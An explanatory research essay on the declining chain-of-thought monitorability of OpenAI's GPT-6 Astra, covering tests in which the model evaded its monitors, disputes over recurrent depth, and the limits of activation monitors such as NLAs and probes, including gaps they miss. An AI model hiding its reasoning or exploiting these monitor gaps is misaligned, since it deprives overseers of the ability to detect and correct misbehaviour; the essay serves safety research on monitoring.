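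OpenAI relied on it heavily. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) explains that if developers reward a model only for its results and never for how its reasoning looks, training gives it no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also co-wrote the 2025 warning (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

The concern began with a news report that GPT-6 Astra's new architecture could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if true, this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The model's system card then reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has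 tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the model could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no sign of hidden messages within ordinary-looking reasoning. So the tests show an ability to evade monitoring more than a tendency to do so. But monitors are needed most when a model has that tendency, and behavioural tests might not reveal it.

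The cause of Astra's loss of monitorability is disputed. Astra uses recurrent depth, which runs some layers repeatedly before the model writes a token and so lets it do more reasoning silently. OpenAI says the loss is mostly or entirely unrelated to this, but *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* (2026) doubts that. OpenAI's later *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the problem would not disappear with a different architecture. It found that models that predict text better can also solve more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can give models more control over what they write. These abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

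Pachocki says that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", and he hopes to combine the method with monitors that have direct access to a network's activations. However, *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026) says that OpenAI does not yet use other methods based on model internals and that there is "no promising backup plan".

When a model no longer writes down its reasoning, the obvious place to look for it is the model's activations. Activations may also be harder for a model to control than text, since a concept still appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5's J-space after the model was told to ignore it. But current tools for reading activations are a poor substitute for written reasoning. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so covering a 10,000-token response would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it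 impractical to cover anything much longer, so NLAs can't be used to monitor all of an agent's long task. Probes need little enough compute to run on everything, but someone has to decide in advance what they should detect.

In the blackmail scenario, which allows a direct comparison, Opus 4.6's text expressed awareness of being tested more often than the NLA detected it. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, but even the NLA's descriptions of tokens next to such a remark didn't mention a test. Probes that need little compute could select passages for the NLA to describe, but it would then miss anything the probes hadn't flagged.

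While some models still write readable reasoning, researchers could measure how well activation monitors would make up for its loss. They could choose misbehaviour that the reasoning reveals and check whether a monitor that uses only activations also detects it. They could then give the model tasks it can do with or without written reasoning, and test whether the monitor still works when the model writes none. Some prompts should instruct the model to evade the monitor, as in OpenAI's tests of Astra.
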